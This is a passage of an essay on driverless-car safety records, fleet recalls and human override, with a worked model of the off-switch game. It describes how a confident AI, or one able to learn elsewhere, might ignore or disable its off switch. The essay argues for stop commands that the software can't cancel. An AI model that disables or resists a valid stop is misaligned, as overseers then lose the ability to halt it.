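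Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes serious enough to report and found that 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When someone was aboard the driverless car, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 per cent of the gap, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

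The choice of benchmark matters a lot in some cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate only 35 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but the two San Francisco figures cover different crashes in different years. IIHS also probably made Waymo look worse than it was by comparing its cars, which drove mainly in the city itself, with human drivers across the wider urban area, including Oakland.

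A report on New York went further and claimed that Waymos have more serious crashes per mile than the city's taxis and hired cars. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, rejects this. By Waymo's count, its cars have one serious crash per 90 million miles, while the US averages about one road death per 80 million. For the report to be right, New York's taxi and hired-car drivers would have to cause serious injuries less often than the average American driver is in a fatal crash, which is very hard to believe unless the report counts serious injuries differently.

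Other objections are stronger. Beating the human average is an easier test than matching the "careful and competent" driver of British law. The cars keep to mapped city roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, and they have hardly driven in snow. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can run the same test on them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes an industry with no common standard for comparison. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argues that we don't know yet.

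Much of the analysis also comes from Waymo itself. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of the figures accepts that outsiders should do more of the analysis, but points out that the data is public and few have tried. Even outsiders depend on the companies' own accounts of crashes. When Jang had a language model read these accounts, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the contact data showed this.

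In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the ethical objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that patients would have died anyway. The comparison is a fair argument for supervision and consent, but a less persuasive one for keeping driverless cars off the road, since regulators approve drugs that harm some patients if they help many more.

On balance, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on city streets. It has little bearing on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out and which California has now closed to Waymo.

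The safety record of driverless cars does not show that override is unnecessary. Those cars could get help from remote staff, and the company could pull them off the road in bad weather. Nobody has measured how the same cars would perform without that support. Crash counts also leave out incidents such as a car delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

### The off-switch game

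Even a machine that is usually right may do better by letting a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this is true. In its model, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human, but without certainty about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

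If the human always judges correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether an action is good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. The paper gives the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

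A simple model shows how much the stakes matter. In it, the machine is right with probability *P*, and the human judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the machine is right or wrong. A right action gains 1, a wrong one loses *L*, and stopping gives 0.

- Acting alone gives *P* − (1 − *P*)*L* on average.
- Deferring gives *Pq* − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)*L*, because a wrong action goes ahead only if the human also gets it wrong.

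When *L* is 1, acting gives 2*P* − 1 and deferring gives *P* + *q* − 1. If *P* is above one half, deferring gives more than acting only when *q* is greater than *P*, so the human has to be better than the machine. This requirement is the usual argument against override.

If a wrong action now loses 1,000 and *P* is 0.99, acting alone gives 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. Deferring gives 10.99*q* − 10, which is better when *q* is above about 0.09. A human who is wrong nine times out of ten would still be worth asking, because she sometimes prevents the loss of 1,000.

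But the machine can also stop, which gives 0. Deferring to the human beats stopping only when *q* is above about 0.91. When *q* is between 0.09 and 0.91, deferring is better than going ahead but worse than stopping.

| Human's accuracy, *q* | Act alone | Defer | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9.01 | −9.45 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.50 | −9.01 | −4.51 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.90 | −9.01 | −0.11 | 0 | Stop |
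| 0.95 | −9.01 | 0.44 | 0 | Defer |

The kind of mistake a worker makes also matters. Suppose a cautious worker blocks 99 per cent of wrong actions but also half of the right ones. She is correct only about half the time, yet deferring to her gives a value of about 0.4, while deferring to someone who judges both right and wrong actions correctly 90 per cent of the time gives −0.11. For a question such as whether a school bus has its signals on, a company should therefore want workers who say no when they are unsure. Measuring them on speed and overall accuracy could instead reward them for saying yes when they are unsure.

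### What the model leaves out

The game leaves out the time it takes to ask a person. In the last row of the table, a delay that lowered the payoff by more than 0.44 would outweigh the benefit of asking. On a freeway, a delay can be fatal, so the car has to handle emergency braking by itself.

The game also assumes no penalty for stopping, which is much more realistic for a tractor in a field than for a car in a fast lane. If stopping carried a penalty of 20, acting alone, at −9.01, would be the better of the two options, even with a one per cent chance of disaster.

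My version assumes that the human and the machine make mistakes independently. But a remote worker sees the street through the car's own cameras, so a dirty lens or a bad angle can mislead both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game, the human is the robot's only source of information and the two play just once. A robot that could learn elsewhere might disable the switch, gather more facts and then decide. Making a robot very unsure of itself wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be of little use.

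Later papers mostly confirm that human error is the weak point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the finding that a robot confident of its goal has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. For a real car, it seems safer to make the stop command work regardless of what the software has calculated.

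### Rejecting advice and resisting a stop

A Waymo that ignores a worker's suggested path because a cyclist is coming is doing something quite different from the robot that disables its switch. The car sets off only if the worker proposes a movement and the car's software accepts it, so either can keep the car still. This makes a wrong movement less likely, since both must be wrong, as they were in Austin, but it also makes a stuck car harder to free.

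No published account describes a driverless car resisting being stopped, in the sense of carrying on after receiving and understanding a valid order to stop. The Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol officers appears to have misread the situation, which is dangerous but calls for better perception. A car that delays handing over control in a tight bend comes closer to resistance, but the delay is brief and its designers chose it.

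The practical test of override is whether a person can stop the vehicle, which matters much more than whether it accepts route suggestions. A company should be able to show that a stop order works at any speed and that the driving software can't cancel it. It should also be able to show how long the order takes to work.

### Failures that every car shares

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make theirs separately. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stranded on any day. If they fail separately, about four get stranded each day, and almost never more than 15. If they fail for a shared reason, all 4,000 get stranded together about once every 1,000 days. The average is the same, but only the second case needs someone with power over the whole fleet.

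Waymo's recalls show that many driverless cars can share the same fault. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones, and the regulator said all of them had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. Five months later the company issued two more recalls of its whole fleet, one again over closed freeway lanes and the other because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

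The two November recalls came days after California banned robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault and that it was still working on a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The state therefore had to take the cars off the freeway before the engineers had a fix, which is a good argument for keeping an override outside the company.

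On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to 90 minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) attributes the count to the city's traffic police. The passengers needed doors that opened and someone who could move the cars. A remote command to stop would have been useless because the cars had already stopped.

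A hacker could deliberately make many vehicles fail at once. That is a reason to keep overrides, but a remote override could also let an intruder in. The most useful overrides in an attack are ones that don't use the network, such as opening a door to keep the car from moving or cutting its 12-volt supply. Companies have little commercial reason to add more of these overrides, so they may last only where regulators require them.

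### Surprises, and the public's patience

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how, as Waymo grows, cars in its 15 cities also encounter new situations for which they have no set response. On the Fourth of July, these included a lit firework in the road, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026).

Suppose a certain unexpected situation comes up once every 10 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about every two and a half weeks, and a fleet ten times larger would encounter it about every two days. The software can learn from each case, so that situation will probably stop requiring a person. But larger fleets in more cities will keep encountering new ones, and the need for human help will shrink only if the software improves faster than the fleet grows.

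Voters who don't trust driverless cars may demand that officials have the power to override them, even where the statistics don't show a need for it. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the US motoring organisation, only 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in one. Such fear often fades once people have used a service, but it still has political effects. The New Republic reports that New York City's mayor let Waymo's testing permit expire and that the state's governor withdrew a plan to allow driverless services outside the city.

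### Control without a hand on the wheel

Philosophers have asked whether people can control a machine that nobody is steering. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to have more control than just pressing a button on a computer's advice. In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for this kind of control.

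One condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A car meets this condition when it slows near a school because children might run out, but not when it drives into a closed construction zone. The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand what it can do and to accept moral responsibility for its effects.

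On this account, a steering wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The Uber driver in Tempe had a wheel and a brake, but neither she nor the software responded properly to a woman crossing the road. A Zoox has no wheel but could in principle be under better control.

One objection is that the theory doesn't settle whose reasons count. A passenger wants to arrive, a pedestrian wants to cross, and a fire crew wants the street clear. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to address this in 2020 by ranking reasons according to how close they are to the act. A driver's plan to turn left is close, while society's wish for safe roads is more distant. The ranking helps describe conflicts between reasons but doesn't determine which reason should prevail.

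I think a more serious objection is that a company could point to careful design and a responsible executive, and claim meaningful control of a car that nobody can stop. Good design can't replace a stop command, because the command is for the cases the designers got wrong. The theory works better as an addition to override, as a way to check whether the people with the power to intervene understand the machine well enough to use that power.

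### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a different danger in her 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can protect a company or a technology in the same way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

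The Tempe crash fits Elish's pattern of operators taking blame out of proportion to their control. The driver got a criminal record and Uber faced no charge, though Uber had chosen the software, the one-second pause and the single driver. Crash investigators did find the driver at fault, but Elish's argument can hold even when the operator is at fault.

Her idea also suggests how people could keep the power to override in name only. A company may find it useful to keep someone officially in charge who can no longer help, because that person is then held responsible for a crash instead of the company. The drivers in London's supervised taxis face this risk, and so do remote workers who have a few seconds to judge an unfamiliar street.

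Britain's user-in-charge immunity is a direct remedy because it protects people from blame for driving they didn't do. It may weaken their reason to stay ready, but that seems a minor drawback while the car is driving itself, because the law no longer relies on them to watch. However, the protection ends when the transition period does, so a driver who tries in good faith to take over but is too slow could still be blamed for the system's failure.

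When nobody is aboard, fewer people can be held responsible. In Britain, a licensed operator will have to detect and respond to problems, which it can hardly do without some way of stopping the car. In the United States, recalls and lawsuits put less direct pressure on companies to keep that ability. Legal responsibility therefore gives companies a reason to keep the power to override for themselves and to take controls away from passengers, who might use them badly.

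### Forecasts

Most forecasts suggest that cars with steering wheels will be around for a long time. In a 2025 forecast cited by The New Republic, S&P Global Mobility expects autonomous vehicles to make up 0.5 per cent of the US light-vehicle market in 2035, or about 85,000 vehicles. Americans have 285 million registered vehicles. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said that even if every new car had a new safety feature, the feature would probably take 25 years to reach the whole fleet. Most US drivers in 2040 will probably still be able to take the wheel, though they may not do it well.

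Taxis could change much faster. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 driverless taxis in 2030. Waymo's fleet grew from just over 3,000 in February 2026 to 4,488 in November. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, Waymo alone would reach 35,000 around the end of 2030. Growth is rarely that steady, and the freeway ban may slow it, but the forecast now looks plausible.

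These forecasts cover the number of vehicles but not the number of people who can stop them. At Waymo's February ratio, 35,000 cars would need about 800 remote workers on duty. If requests per mile fell by three-quarters, 200 workers could handle an ordinary day. A power cut across one large city could still strand more cars than those 200 could help, so the number on duty in 2030 will depend partly on whether regulators require enough staff for an ordinary day or for an emergency.
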